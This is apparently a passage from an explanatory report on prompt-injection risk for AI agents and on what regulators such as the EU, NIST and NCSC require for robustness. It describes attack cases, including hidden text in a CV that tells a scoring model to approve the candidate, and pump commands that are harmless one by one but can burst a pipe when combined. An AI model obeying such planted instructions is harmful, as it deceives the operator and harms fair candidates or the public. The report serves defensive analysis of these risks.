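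Attackers can also cause harm through actions the agent must be allowed to take. David C describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for an interview. The recruiter could take away all of the model's tools, but the model would still have to produce a score, and a high score is all the candidate wants. No permission setting can separate an honest high score from a manipulated one. The recruiter could strip hidden text from CVs or check a sample by hand, but a candidate could still mislead the model with visible text.

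Harmless actions can also add up to a harmful one. Every command to the water company's pumps might be within the safe range, but switching the pumps on and off rapidly can create pressure waves that burst a pipe. Engineers can limit how often the pumps switch, but only if they think of this attack first, so they are back to imagining attacks and blocking them one at a time.

An operator can also narrow the agent's job. Reid and colleagues consider restricting the scope of agents in open environments, as an alternative to letting general-purpose agents take part under shared, decentralised governance. David C goes further and says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

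The two invented agents therefore need different standards. The shopping agent probably needs only a measured attack success rate and a spending limit low enough to make attacks unprofitable. The water company should insist on a guarantee for its control software, and treat the model's resistance to attack as a second line of defence. The CV scorer is harder to protect because attackers target its judgement. Its operator has to rely mainly on the model's measured robustness and on human checks, and should not use the scorer if these aren't good enough.

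### What regulators and developers ask for

The EU's AI Act already has a robustness provision, which the European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces in full. High-risk AI systems must have an "appropriate" level of robustness and be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those arising from interaction with people or other systems. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against inputs designed to make the model err.

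Article 15 doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or a number of attempts. Developers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article has no matching requirement for robustness. The article's requirement of resilience against third parties comes closest to the standard based on adaptive attempts, but it lacks the numbers that would make it testable. The article also allows developers to achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, which could include designs that limit the harm a model can do after a successful attack.

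These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. This category includes AI used in employment and critical infrastructure, so it would probably cover the CV scorer and the water company's agent, but not an ordinary shopping agent. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

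Technical standards could make the article's wording more precise, and a company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Nolte's *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* had already identified shortcomings in the article and tried to connect its legal terms with machine-learning research, partly to help develop benchmarks.

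In the United States, NIST has mostly worked on terminology and measurement. In its January 2024 guide to attacks on machine learning, NIST concluded that there was "no comprehensive or foolproof solution" to adversarial prompting (quoted in Willison, 2024). The 2025 edition also covered the security of AI agents and, according to the OECD, paired each category of attack with countermeasures and assessed their limits. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) asked the public how to measure and improve the security of agents.

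The latest edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) is a draft dated 9 November 2026, and NIST is accepting comments until 18 December. NIST (2026) says in a bulletin that the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and is meant to inform later standards and practice guides. The draft gives developers and testers the common vocabulary they need to compare attack success rates, but it is not a standard that an agent can pass or fail.

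The NCSC's post is advice, not a legal requirement. It says that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be, and warns against products that claim to "stop" it. David C fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection, which was first described in the 1990s. Few websites had protected themselves by the time attacks peaked around 2010, and defaults became safer only after a decade of breaches. Companies that add language models to most of their software without planning for prompt injection could face a similar wave of breaches.

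OpenAI has also lowered expectations. FDD's *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites a December 2025 CyberScoop report whose headline says that, according to OpenAI, prompt injection may never be "solved" for browser agents such as Atlas. Models have improved since then, and Opus 5 has a clean record in browser tests. This doesn't contradict OpenAI or the NCSC, because injections could become very rare without becoming impossible. For a shopping agent, making them very rare may be enough.
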